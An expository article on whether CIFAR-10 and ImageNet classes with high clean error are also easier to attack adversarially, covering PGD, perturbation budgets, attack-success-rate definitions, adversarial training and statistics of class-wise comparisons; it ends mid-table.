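# Classification error and adversarial vulnerability, class by class

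## Classification errors, adversarial attacks and the question that joins them

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". It makes more mistakes on some of these classes than on others. Someone who knows its inner workings can also make it assign a wrong label by changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. These attacks also succeed more often on some classes than on others. The question is whether the classes with the most mistakes are also the easiest to attack and, if so, why.

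Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 images and test on the other 10,000, which include 1,000 from each class. At first sight, results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the answer is yes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network that labelled 92.9% of the test images correctly but only 83.7% of the cats, usually its worst class. When they attacked a network of the same design, cat was again the weakest class. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) rated 17 CIFAR-10 models built to resist attack and found that cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other four.

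The newer result is less direct than it sounds, because Shah and colleagues ran no attacks. They scored each class by averaging how far the correct class leads its nearest rival on each image, counting misclassified images as zero. A class with many ordinary errors will therefore tend to score badly even if its other images are hard to attack. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in separating ordinary errors from vulnerability to attack.

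Researchers usually report robustness as an average over all classes, but Benz and colleagues point out that a driving system could have good average robustness and still be weak on the class "human".

### What a classifier computes

The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets. The network takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels and produces one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses F(x)ᵢ for the resulting probability of class i given image x, and C(x) for the label, which is the class with the largest F(x)ᵢ.

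An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each). The classifier divides this space into regions and gives every point in a region the same label. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where two classes tie for the highest score. A misclassified image is a point on the wrong side of that surface.

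The clean error of a class is the share of its unaltered test images that the model misclassifies, and its clean accuracy is the share the model classifies correctly. For the cats above, clean error is 16.3%, compared with 7.1% for the whole test set.

A confusion matrix shows which wrong labels the model gives to each class. It has one row for each true class and one column for each possible label, and each cell counts the images with that class and label. If the test set has 1,000 cats and the model labels 83.7% of them correctly, the cell in the cat row and cat column holds 837. The other nine cells in the row add up to the remaining 163, and a large number under "dog" means that the model labelled many cats as dogs. The other cells in the cat column count the images of other classes that the model labelled "cat".

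These errors cluster on CIFAR-10. Benz and colleagues found a nearly symmetric confusion matrix, where confusion between two classes is often about as common in one direction as in the other. They attribute the low accuracy of cat and dog to the animals' shared features. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also reports far more confusion among cat, dog, bird, deer and frog than elsewhere, with automobile and truck far from cat.

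### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to correctly labelled photographs, after which the network labelled both a bus and a dog as an ostrich. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, uses the same one and illustrates it with a panda.

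Adversarial changes harm a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, so a model's tolerance of noise is a poor guide to its behaviour under attack.

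To compare attacks at all, researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make, usually written ε. They measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes δ₁, …, δₙ into a single size. The general formula is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and Carlini and Wagner describe the versions in common use:

- L0 counts how many pixels differ, however large the differences.
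- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so every pixel may move by up to the limit at once.

The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. A usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Changing every value by the full 8 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that researchers often set for the same images. But that L2 budget would let the attacker shift one value by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

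Two other datasets recur, MNIST, which has small grey images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST models can withstand large budgets, commonly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ImageNet models can fail under tiny ones. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet model by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value.

### How an attack finds the change

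Most attacks in this literature are white-box attacks, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

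1. Start from a random point within the budget, which amounts to adding a little noise to the image.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the true class shrinks. Compute also its gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction, up or down, that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value one small step in that direction.
4. If a value has strayed further from the original than the budget permits, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
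5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

For an L∞ budget, the update is xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))], where xₜ is the image after t rounds, y the true class, α the step size and Π the projection. The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" in its name refers to descent on the negative of the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed its forerunner, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). That method takes a single step of the full size ε.

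An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the search missed it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 rounds of PGD from one random start, but only 89.3% against 100 rounds and 20 starts. The success rate of a particular attack, run with a particular effort, is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within the budget.

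The procedure above is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one wrong class chosen in advance, called the target class. The image's true class is called the source class. The algorithm changes only slightly, in that the attacker raises the probability of the target class instead of lowering that of the true class. The task is harder because an image of a cat that must be classified as a truck has to reach the region the model labels "truck", even if the "dog" region is closer. Kotyan (2023), in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*, notes that targeted attacks succeed less often. The result also depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results separately for the easiest wrong class, the hardest one and a random one.

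A targeted attack that makes a model classify cats as dogs corresponds to one cell of the confusion matrix, in the cat row under "dog". An untargeted attack on cats corresponds to all the wrong cells in that row. The question about classes therefore has two versions. The first is whether a class with high clean error is easy to push into any error. The second is whether the confusions an attacker can most easily produce are those the model already makes without an attack.

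### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training shows the network unaltered images and adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on them. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that loop. At each step the training program attacks the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

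min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the parameters, E for the average over images and δ for any change within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

Mądry and colleagues explain the effect with a drawing. It shows points of two classes separated by a straight line, with a square around each point to mark the L∞ budget. The line cuts through some of the squares, and the parts on the wrong side of it contain adversarial examples. A boundary that goes around every square has to bend much more, which takes a larger network. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the resulting models gave every image the same label.

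On CIFAR-10, their large network reached 95.2% clean accuracy under standard training. With adversarial training at a budget of 8, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at the same budget. The adversarially trained network therefore had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%. Robust error is the share of test images misclassified under attack, including those already misclassified without it.

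The budget of 8 is still in use, for example in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). At that budget, the robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have clean accuracies from 82% to 94%, which fall to between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. They are still less accurate on clean images than standard models of the same architecture. Some robust models match or beat the standard one on clean images, but only under the L2 budget of 0.5.

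### Three claims about accuracy and vulnerability

"Low accuracy goes with vulnerability" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The claim here compares classes within one model. If the model makes more errors on clean images of cats than of trucks, an attacker should also find it easier to make the model misclassify cats it had labelled correctly.

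The claim that less accurate models are easier to attack than more accurate ones is a different one because it compares whole models, and a good deal of evidence suggests the opposite. NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. As early as 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that completely fooling a linear classifier with 20% test error took more than twice as much distortion as completely fooling a similar one with 7.4%.

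The same experiment can suggest that inaccuracy goes with robustness when we compare models, but with vulnerability when we compare the classes within them. Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate and harder to attack. Yet Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), found that dog and cat, which already had high clean error under standard training, lost more clean accuracy and gained less protection than other classes.

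The claim that images near a decision boundary are easier to attack is close to true by definition for single images. The distance from a correctly labelled image to the boundary, in the norm that sets the budget, is the size of the smallest change that can alter its label. (A narrow lead in the class scores is only a proxy for that distance.) But many errors in a class do not imply that its other images lie close to the boundary and are easy to attack, because clean error counts the images on the wrong side of the boundary, while the attack success rate counts how many of those on the right side an attack manages to push across.

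Suppose a model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 images of one class, and an attack then succeeds on 80 of the other 800, a success rate of 10%. Of 1,000 images of a second class, the model misclassifies only 20, but the attack succeeds on 588 of the remaining 980, a rate of 60%. The first class has ten times the clean error of the second but a much lower attack success rate. The definitions allow this, so whether real classes behave this way has to be measured.

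## How attack success is compared across classes

Most benchmarks report robust accuracy, and papers that compare classes tend to report robust accuracy or robust error for each class. These measures don't reliably show whether classes with many ordinary errors are also easy to attack, because robust error rises with clean error even when the attack works equally well on every class.

### Why robust error contains clean error

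Take one class and call its clean error E, its robust error R and its attack success rate S, all as fractions. A share E of the images is wrong from the start. The attack then turns a share S of the remaining 1 − E into errors. Adding the two groups gives

R = E + (1 − E) × S.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) write the same identity in terms of accuracy, with accuracy under attack equal to clean accuracy times (1 − S).

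Suppose an attack succeeds on exactly half of the correctly classified images in every class, so no class is more vulnerable than any other. A class with 14% clean error and one with 3% then compare as follows.

| | Hard class | Easy class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 14% | 3% |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Robust error | 57% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy lost to the attack | 43 points | 48.5 points |

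When S is the same for every class, the identity becomes R = S + (1 − S) × E, so R rises linearly with E. The correlation between clean error and robust error across classes is then 1, although the attack works no better on hard classes than on easy ones. The hard class could have the higher robust error even if the attack succeeded less often on it. If the attack succeeded on only 45% of the hard class's correctly classified images, that class's robust error would be 52.7%, compared with 51.5% for the easy class.

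Subtracting clean error from robust error overcorrects. The difference is the accuracy lost to the attack, (1 − E) × S. When success rates are equal, this loss is smaller for the hard class because that class had less accuracy to lose. The last row of the table, read alone, therefore makes the easy class look more vulnerable.

The attack success rate is S = (R − E) / (1 − E), where R is the robust error and E is the clean error. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has 12.7% clean error and 54.2% robust error, so its attack success rate is 41.5 / 87.3, or about 48%. The same calculation works for any published table of per-class errors, as long as the clean and robust errors come from the same trained network.

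The identity assumes that an attack never corrects a misclassified image, but this sometimes happens. *TA3* (Jin and Chen, 2024) describes a system for testing classifiers against attacks. The system sorts test images by true label, label before the attack and label after it, and one category holds the images that an attack accidentally moved from a wrong label to the right one. These images still count towards robust error as defined here, since the attacker could have left them alone. A program that attacks every test image and then counts the correct labels will therefore report a slightly lower robust error, and the difference can be largest for the classes with the most clean errors.

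### One name for several rates

Papers use the name "attack success rate" for different quantities. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which is the definition used here. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) prefer the success rate to robust accuracy because robust accuracy reflects a model's clean performance as much as its robustness. But their formula gives the share of all images whose predicted label changes, so an attack succeeds if it moves a misclassified cat from "dog" to "frog", or from "dog" to "cat". They note that their rate equals one minus robust accuracy only if the model has 100% clean accuracy.

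*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of all test images, and acknowledges that the result carries the same information as robust accuracy. A per-class rate calculated this way includes clean error, just as robust error does. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) divide by correctly classified images for untargeted attacks but by all images for targeted ones. A class's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

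### The images that remain

Counting only correctly classified images removes clean error from the calculation, but it does not make the classes fully comparable. It excludes the most difficult images of the hard class, because the model has already misclassified them. The comparison is therefore between the 86% of one class and the 97% of another that the model classified correctly.

The effect can be large. Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each, and in each class 200 images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small perturbation can change their predicted label. The model misclassifies 140 of these borderline images in the first class and 30 in the second, and it classifies all other images correctly. An attack with a small budget flips every correctly classified borderline image and no others. It succeeds on 60 of the 860 correctly classified images in the first class (7%)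 and on 170 of 970 in the second (18%). The class with more clean errors looks much safer, although both classes have the same number of borderline images and a robust error of 20%.

I know of no single rate that avoids this problem, so it helps to see clean error and attack success rate side by side for every class.

This kind of selection also tends to bias the comparison against the hypothesis, because it removes the weakest images from the hard classes. If hard classes still have higher attack success rates than easy ones, the evidence for a link is stronger than it would seem from the rates alone.

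### Budgets that are too large or too small

A budget large enough to fool every image hides all differences between classes, because S and R are then 100% everywhere. A very weak attack also hides them, because both stay near 0%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers, leaving out the images each model already misclassified. Carlini and Wagner's attack and one other strong attack reached almost 100% targeted success on almost all the models, while the single-step fast gradient sign method stayed below 3% at every setting. Neither result could have been used to rank the models or classes.

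The 100% ceiling on success rates is a particular problem for networks with standard training, because attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 succeed on almost every image. Near the ceiling, a handful of images determines how the classes rank. For a class with 900 images, the difference between success rates of 98% and 99.5% is about 14 images.

A budget at which the attack succeeds about half the time leaves the most room for classes to differ, but several budgets are better than one. Dong and colleagues plotted success against budget and against the number of attack steps, and found that which of two defences is more robust can depend on where along the curve they are compared. They compared models, but the curves of two classes can cross in the same way. *RoBIC* (2021) makes the more general objection that the probability of success and the average distortion both depend on the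 attack and its settings, so neither is a property of the model alone. Comparing classes within one model removes part of this difficulty, because every class faces the same attack. It does not help if the search gets stuck more often on some classes than on others.

### Measuring distance instead of success

Another approach is to drop the fixed budget and record how much change each image needs. For a correctly classified image x with true class y, the smallest successful perturbation is

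d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) ≠ y.

The mean of d(x) over the correctly classified images of a class then measures how hard that class is to attack. The success rate S at budget ε is the share of those images with d(x) no larger than ε, so the mean equals the area above the curve of S against ε and summarises all budgets at once. The mean also has no ceiling, so it can still differ between two classes that both have a 100% success rate at a budget of 8, for example if one had already reached 100% at a budget of 2.

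A few very resistant images can pull the mean up, so a median or another percentile is often safer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the distortion at which attacks succeed on 90% of images. They compute it for whole models, but it can also be computed for a single class. Weak attacks tend to miss the smallest successful perturbation, which makes every class look more robust than it is.

Misclassified images also complicate this measure because the model is wrong without any change, so their smallest perturbation is zero. Including these zeros mixes clean error back into the measure, while excluding them again limits it to the selected set of correctly classified images.

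The per-class GREAT Score, from the GF-Score paper that Shah and colleagues published in April 2026, includes the zeros. For an image x with true class y, the score is

g(x) = √(π/2) × max( p_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of p_j(x), 0 ),

where p_j(x) is the output for class j, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The score of class k is the average over its n_k images, Ω_k = (1/n_k) Σ g(xᵢ). Shah and colleagues present g(x) as a guaranteed lower bound on the L2 perturbation needed to change the label. It runs from 0 to about 1.25.

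Because g(x) is zero for every misclassified image, the class score factors into

Ω_k = (1 − E_k) × (average of g over the correctly classified images of class k).

The first factor is clean accuracy. If the hard and easy classes above had the same average lead on the images the model gets right, the hard class would still score 11% lower (0.86 against 0.97). Dividing Ω_k by 1 − E_k would remove this factor but not the selection effect.

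Another reason for caution about reading the score as a distance is that Shah and colleagues can rescale the model's raw outputs before computing it. They choose the scaling number, called the temperature, so that the ranking of models by score best matches their ranking by clean accuracy. Rescaling can widen or narrow the lead of the top class without moving the decision boundary.

To summarise how unequal the K classes of a model are, Shah and colleagues propose four metrics:

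- The Robustness Disparity Index is the highest class score minus the lowest.
- The Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient is Σᵢ Σⱼ |Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ| / (2K²Ω̄), where Ω̄ is the mean class score. It is zero when all classes score the same.
- Worst-Case Class Robustness is the lowest class score.
- The Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score is Ω̄ minus λ times the disparity index, with λ set to 0.5 in their experiments.

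The range and the Gini coefficient can rank models differently by how equal their scores are across classes. Among the CIFAR-10 models, the one with the smallest range (0.11) has a Gini coefficient of 0.19, while the one with the largest range (0.43) has a coefficient of 0.14. The first model's scores are all low, so the gaps between them are small in absolute terms but large relative to the mean.

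### A matrix for targeted attacks

Targeted attacks have a separate success rate for each ordered pair of source and target classes. As *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) points out, a classifier with n classes faces n(n − 1) kinds of targeted attack, which makes 90 for CIFAR-10. The success rates fit in a matrix like the confusion matrix, with source classes as rows and target classes as columns. Each cell gives the share of the source class's images that the attack causes the classifier to label as the target class.

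A row's average measures how easily an attacker can move images out of a class and into a chosen one, while a column's average measures how easily images of other classes can be moved into it. A class can be high on one measure and low on the other, so "vulnerable class" is ambiguous for targeted attacks unless the direction is specified.

A row average also differs from the untargeted success rate. Suppose an attacker can turn every cat into a dog but into nothing else. The untargeted success rate for cats is 100%, while the row average is 1/9, or 11%. If the attacker can turn half of the trucks into any class and the other half into none, both figures for trucks are 50%. Cats are then more vulnerable than trucks to untargeted attack but less vulnerable to targeted attack. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) counts how many of the nine wrong classes the attack can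 reach from each image. The images with a count of zero are the ones that survive an untargeted attack.

Published robustness figures for a pair of classes can count failed targeted attacks against the model. *On Configurable Defense* defines robustness for a pair as the share of adversarial examples that the model still assigns to the source class. If an attacker tries to make the model classify a cat as a truck, but the model classifies it as a dog, this robustness falls even though the targeted attack failed.

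Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, look at the columns of the ordinary confusion matrix instead. Their class false positive score for class c is

CFPS(c) = (images of other classes labelled c) / (all misclassified images).

The score can be computed on clean or attacked images. The scores of all classes add up to one, so the average score in a ten-class problem is 0.1. Because the score is a share of errors, it stays the same if a model makes twice as many errors in the same proportions. It therefore doesn't measure how often images from other classes are misclassified into a given class. To measure that, one would divide the number of such errors by the number of images in the other classes.

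The score also overlaps with clean error. If confusion between any two classes were equally common in both directions, each class would gain as many misclassified images as it lost. With equal class sizes, its false positive score would then be its clean error divided by the sum of all the clean errors, and the score would add no new information. Benz and colleagues found a nearly symmetric confusion matrix on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the score adds information there only where the matrix departs from symmetry.

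Medi and colleagues report the score alongside what they call class-wise accuracy, but their formula differs from the usual one. They add the number of class c images labelled c to the number of images from other classes not labelled c, then divide by the size of the whole test set. On CIFAR-10, a class could have all 1,000 of its images misclassified and still reach 90%, provided the model never gave that class's label to any other image. These figures are therefore not comparable with the clean accuracies in other papers.

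### Images that already have the target label

Models give some images the target label before any attack. For example, a model may already label a dog as "cat" when the attacker's target is "cat". Dong and colleagues divide targeted successes by all test images, so such an image counts as a success.

Ordinary classification error also affects comparisons of backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a small pattern, the trigger, later produces a chosen label. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on untampered labels and showed it test images with the trigger. The network had no backdoor, but it labelled 6.1% of the dogs as cats and 0.1% of the trucks as deer. Dey and Islam conclude that success rates for different pairs of classes are not comparable unless one also knows how often a network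 without a backdoor makes the same errors.

The same holds for adversarial perturbations. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of the images that do not yet have the target label, for both pairs. If we also count the images that already had the target label before the attack, the rates are 15.5% for dogs into cats and 10.1% for trucks into deer. The attack seems about 1.5 times as effective on the first pair, but the whole difference comes from ordinary classification error. Correlating such rates with the clean confusion matrix therefore partly correlates the matrix with itself. The cleanest remedy is to count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, as for untargeted attacks.

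### Which target the attacker chooses

Carlini and Wagner target a random wrong class, the easiest one or the hardest one, and the success rate for the same source class can vary widely with this choice. Researchers often approximate the easiest, or nearest, class by the one with the second-highest probability, and the hardest by the one with the lowest.

With a perfect attack, success against the nearest target equals untargeted success, because an attacker who can turn an image into at least one wrong class can turn it into the nearest one. Success against random targets equals the row average of the matrix. Success against the hardest target is the share of images that the attacker can turn into every wrong class, which is never higher than the other two. A class with one close neighbour, such as cat, which is close to dog, may therefore look very vulnerable when the attacker aims for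 the nearest class but ordinary when the target is random or the hardest.

Some target classes are also harder to reach than others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested five target classes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's. Averaged over seven models, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 40.5% when it was "road". The success rate for "road" ranged from 14.6% on one model to 93.1% on another, so a target's difficulty also depends on the model.

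Whether an attack is targeted or untargeted may matter less for larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested images from 64 to 400 pixels wide, all larger than those in CIFAR-10, and found that forcing a particular label took only modestly more distortion than forcing any error. The difference shrank as resolution increased.

### What ten classes can establish

Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so every rate has a sampling error. The usual 95% margin for a share p measured on n images is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the hard class above, with 860 correctly classified images and a success rate of 50%, that is about 3.3 percentage points either way. The difference between the success rates of the hard and easy classes has a margin of about 4.6 points, so a smaller gap could easily be due to chance. Neither margin includes the variation from retraining the network from a different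 random start.

Estimates are less precise for pairs of classes and for datasets with many classes. If each image gets one random target, each cell of the CIFAR-10 matrix is estimated from about 111 images, and the margin of error at a 50% success rate grows to 9 points. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images across 1,000 classes, or 50 per class, so the margin for each class is 14 points.

Shah and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 images per class, all ten class GREAT Scores lie within 0.069 of their true values, with 95% confidence. The bound on the error in the gap between the best and worst class is twice that, about 0.14, which exceeds the 0.11 gap in their most even model. Such bounds are cautious and the real error is probably much smaller, but small disparities deserve little weight.

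The usual summary of how clean error relates to attack success rate across classes is a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's is the same calculation applied to ranks, so it measures only whether the two orderings agree. With ten classes, the choice of coefficient can decide the result. If nine classes show no relation and the tenth lies five standard deviations above their mean on both measures, Pearson's coefficient is 0.71 and Spearman's is 0.27. On CIFAR-10, cat could easily be that tenth class. But Spearman's coefficient gives full weight to the order of classes even when they differ by less than their sampling error. Reporting both coefficients with a plot of the ten points takes little extra work.

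A Pearson correlation over ten classes must reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and Spearman's coefficient must reach about 0.65. The Pearson threshold follows from t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²), which must exceed 2.31 for n = 10. If the true correlation were 0.5, only about three experiments in ten would reach the Pearson threshold, so a non-significant result over ten classes is weak evidence that no link exists. An observed correlation of 0.8 is significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95.

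The test also uses a correlation of zero as its null hypothesis. This is appropriate when comparing clean error with attack success rate, but not when comparing it with robust error, because one would expect a correlation of 1 there if all classes were equally vulnerable.

Testing more models on CIFAR-10 can show that a pattern is stable across networks, but there are still only ten classes for correlating clean error with attack success. The classes are also not independent. Six are animals, which models often confuse, and four are vehicles, which they mostly classify correctly. If attacks also worked better on animals, for whatever reason, the correlation could be high even if clean error had no bearing on vulnerability within either group.

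## Per-class measurements under untargeted attacks

Xu and colleagues' results for two classes show that clean error does not always fully explain a difference in vulnerability between classes. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training and then attacked it with an L∞ budget of 8. The network classified 93% of clean automobiles correctly and 67% of attacked ones. For cats, which had five times the clean error, the figures were 65% and 17%. The attack therefore succeeded on 28% of the correctly classified automobiles and 74% of the correctly classified cats.

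Cat and automobile are the two extremes, though, and two classes can't establish a trend. If classification error and adversarial vulnerability are linked in general, the other eight classes should follow the same trend between those extremes. The link should also appear in other networks, under other attacks and on other datasets.

### The weak classes are much the same across networks

For each network, Benz and colleagues measured how far each class's clean accuracy lies above or below the network's average. They compared these profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between standard networks of different designs was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, above 0.88 on ImageNet and above 0.83 on CIFAR-100. Changing the training algorithm's settings hardly changed the profiles, with similarities above 0.97. Similarity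 was weaker on digits, averaging about 0.84 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and reaching only 0.64 between two small networks on MNIST, where networks make so few errors that chance matters more.

The cosine similarity of deviations from the mean is Pearson's coefficient, so these figures are correlations between the clean accuracy of one network and that of another. They are good evidence that the dataset mostly determines which classes are hard, but they provide no evidence about whether the hard classes are easy to attack.

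The ranking of classes under attack is about as stable. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of adversarial training and ran five attacks on each, at a budget of about 8. Three were white-box attacks (the single-step fast gradient sign method, 20-step PGD and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack), and two were black-box attacks, which work without access to the network's parameters. Automobile had the highest robust accuracy and cat the lowest in all 20 combinations. Under PGD, for example, the network given the basic form of adversarial training classified 71.6% of automobiles correctly and 25.3% of cats.

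All five attacks limit the largest change to any pixel value (an L∞ limit). Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, compared this kind of limit with one on the number of pixels changed. They attacked seven network designs and three defended networks, either changing one to ten pixels by any amount or changing every pixel value by at most one to ten brightness steps. Birds and cats were easier to attack than frogs and trucks under both kinds of limit, whether the limit was one or ten. However, the experiment used only about ten images per class (100 in total), so a 50% success rate for a class has a margin of error of 31 percentage points either way. The result is therefore weak evidence that the pattern extends beyond L∞ attacks.

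The attack-free scores that Shah and colleagues calculated in 2026 fit the same pattern at the highest and lowest ranks. Cat usually came last, while automobile came first in ten of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, horse in five and truck in two. The agreement is partly due to the scores including clean accuracy.

The pattern does not hold for every kind of change to an image. Benz and colleagues took a standard network with 93.7% clean accuracy and compared adversarial examples, which reduced its accuracy to 59.5%, with natural corruptions such as frost, fog and blur. Cat was the weakest class under attack, but dog was the weakest under most of the corruptions. Under random noise, overall accuracy fell to 41.6%, but frog appeared highly robust because the network began labeling many images of other classes "frog". High accuracy on one class can therefore simply result from the network defaulting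 to that label when its predictions are uncertain.

### Stronger attacks separate the classes further

The choice of attack rarely changes which class is worst, but it changes the gaps in accuracy between classes. Tian and colleagues argue that stronger white-box attacks outperform weaker ones mainly on vulnerable classes. On the network with basic adversarial training, replacing the single-step attack with PGD lowered accuracy on cats from 41.5% to 25.3% and on automobiles from 81.2% to 71.6%.

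The argument is not quite right in percentage points, since accuracy fell by 15.4 points on ships, almost as much as the 16.2 points on cats. The relative drops support it better. As a share of accuracy under the single-step attack, the drop was 39% for cats, 20% for ships and 12% for automobiles.

Even PGD can miss adversarial examples more often in some classes than in others. It relies on the gradient of the loss, which can be a poor guide when the network gives several classes similar probabilities. Tian and colleagues found that similar probabilities were most common for deer and cats in the networks they tested, so they ran PGD again and rescaled the network's raw scores during the attack to widen the differences between the probabilities.

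The effect was greatest on a network trained with hypersphere embedding, a variant of adversarial training that produces unusually even probabilities. Average accuracy under attack fell from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell from 47.9% to 23.0% on deer, but only from 70.5% to 66.9% on horses. Ordinary PGD had made the network seem about as robust on deer as on dogs, when it was much less robust on deer.

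### How much adversarial training widens the gaps

Several of these papers conclude that adversarial training increases the differences between classes. Tian and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training on six datasets, and for each they calculated the variance of class accuracies and the gap between the best and worst class. One of the six, STL-10, is not used in the other studies. It has ten classes similar to those of CIFAR-10 but larger images.

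| Dataset | Variance, standard training | Variance, adversarial training | Ratio | Gap, standard training | Gap, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.11 | 2.71 | 25 | 1.0 points | 6.0 points |
| SVHN | 2.78 | 110.25 | 40 | 5.5 points | 37.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.75 | 284.43 | 26 | 10.8 points | 52.8 points |
| STL-10 | 151.98 | 250.06 | 1.6 | 36.1 points | 51.0 points |
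| CIFAR-100 | 115.62 | 212.82 | 1.8 | 30.0 points | 44.0 points |
| ImageNet | 501.70 | 637.21 | 1.3 | 68.0 points | 78.0 points |

The paper's text reports a 28-fold increase in variance on CIFAR-10, but its table gives about 26-fold. Both figures make the change look larger than it is, because variance is in squared units. The standard deviation grew about fivefold, from 3.3 to 16.9 points.

A more serious problem is that the table compares accuracy on clean images after standard training with accuracy under attack after adversarial training. Both the training and the test change, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase comes from each. The ratio also depends heavily on how much the standard network's accuracy already varied between classes. It is very large on the three datasets where that accuracy was almost equal across classes, but below 2 on the three where it varied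 widely.

Benz and colleagues report CIFAR-10 figures that separate the effect of adversarial training from the effect of an attack. On clean images, the worst class was about 9 points below the average with standard training and about 30 points below with adversarial training. Attacking the adversarially trained network increased the gap only slightly, to a little over 30 points.

The attack was still much more effective on the worst class. The network's average accuracy fell from 78.9% to 48.8%, an attack success rate of 38%. If cat was the worst class both times, as it usually is, accuracy on cats fell from about 49% to less than 19%, so the attack succeeded on roughly 60% or more of the cats that the network had classified correctly. Attack success can therefore differ greatly between classes even when the accuracy gap in percentage points stays nearly constant.

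The widening is smaller on ImageNet. In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with 10-step PGD and attacked it with 40 steps, at an L∞ budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels. They compared it with a standard ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean error, mean | Clean error, standard deviation | Robust error, mean | Robust error, standard deviation |
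|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20.9% | 15.7 points | 94.1% | 4.7 points |
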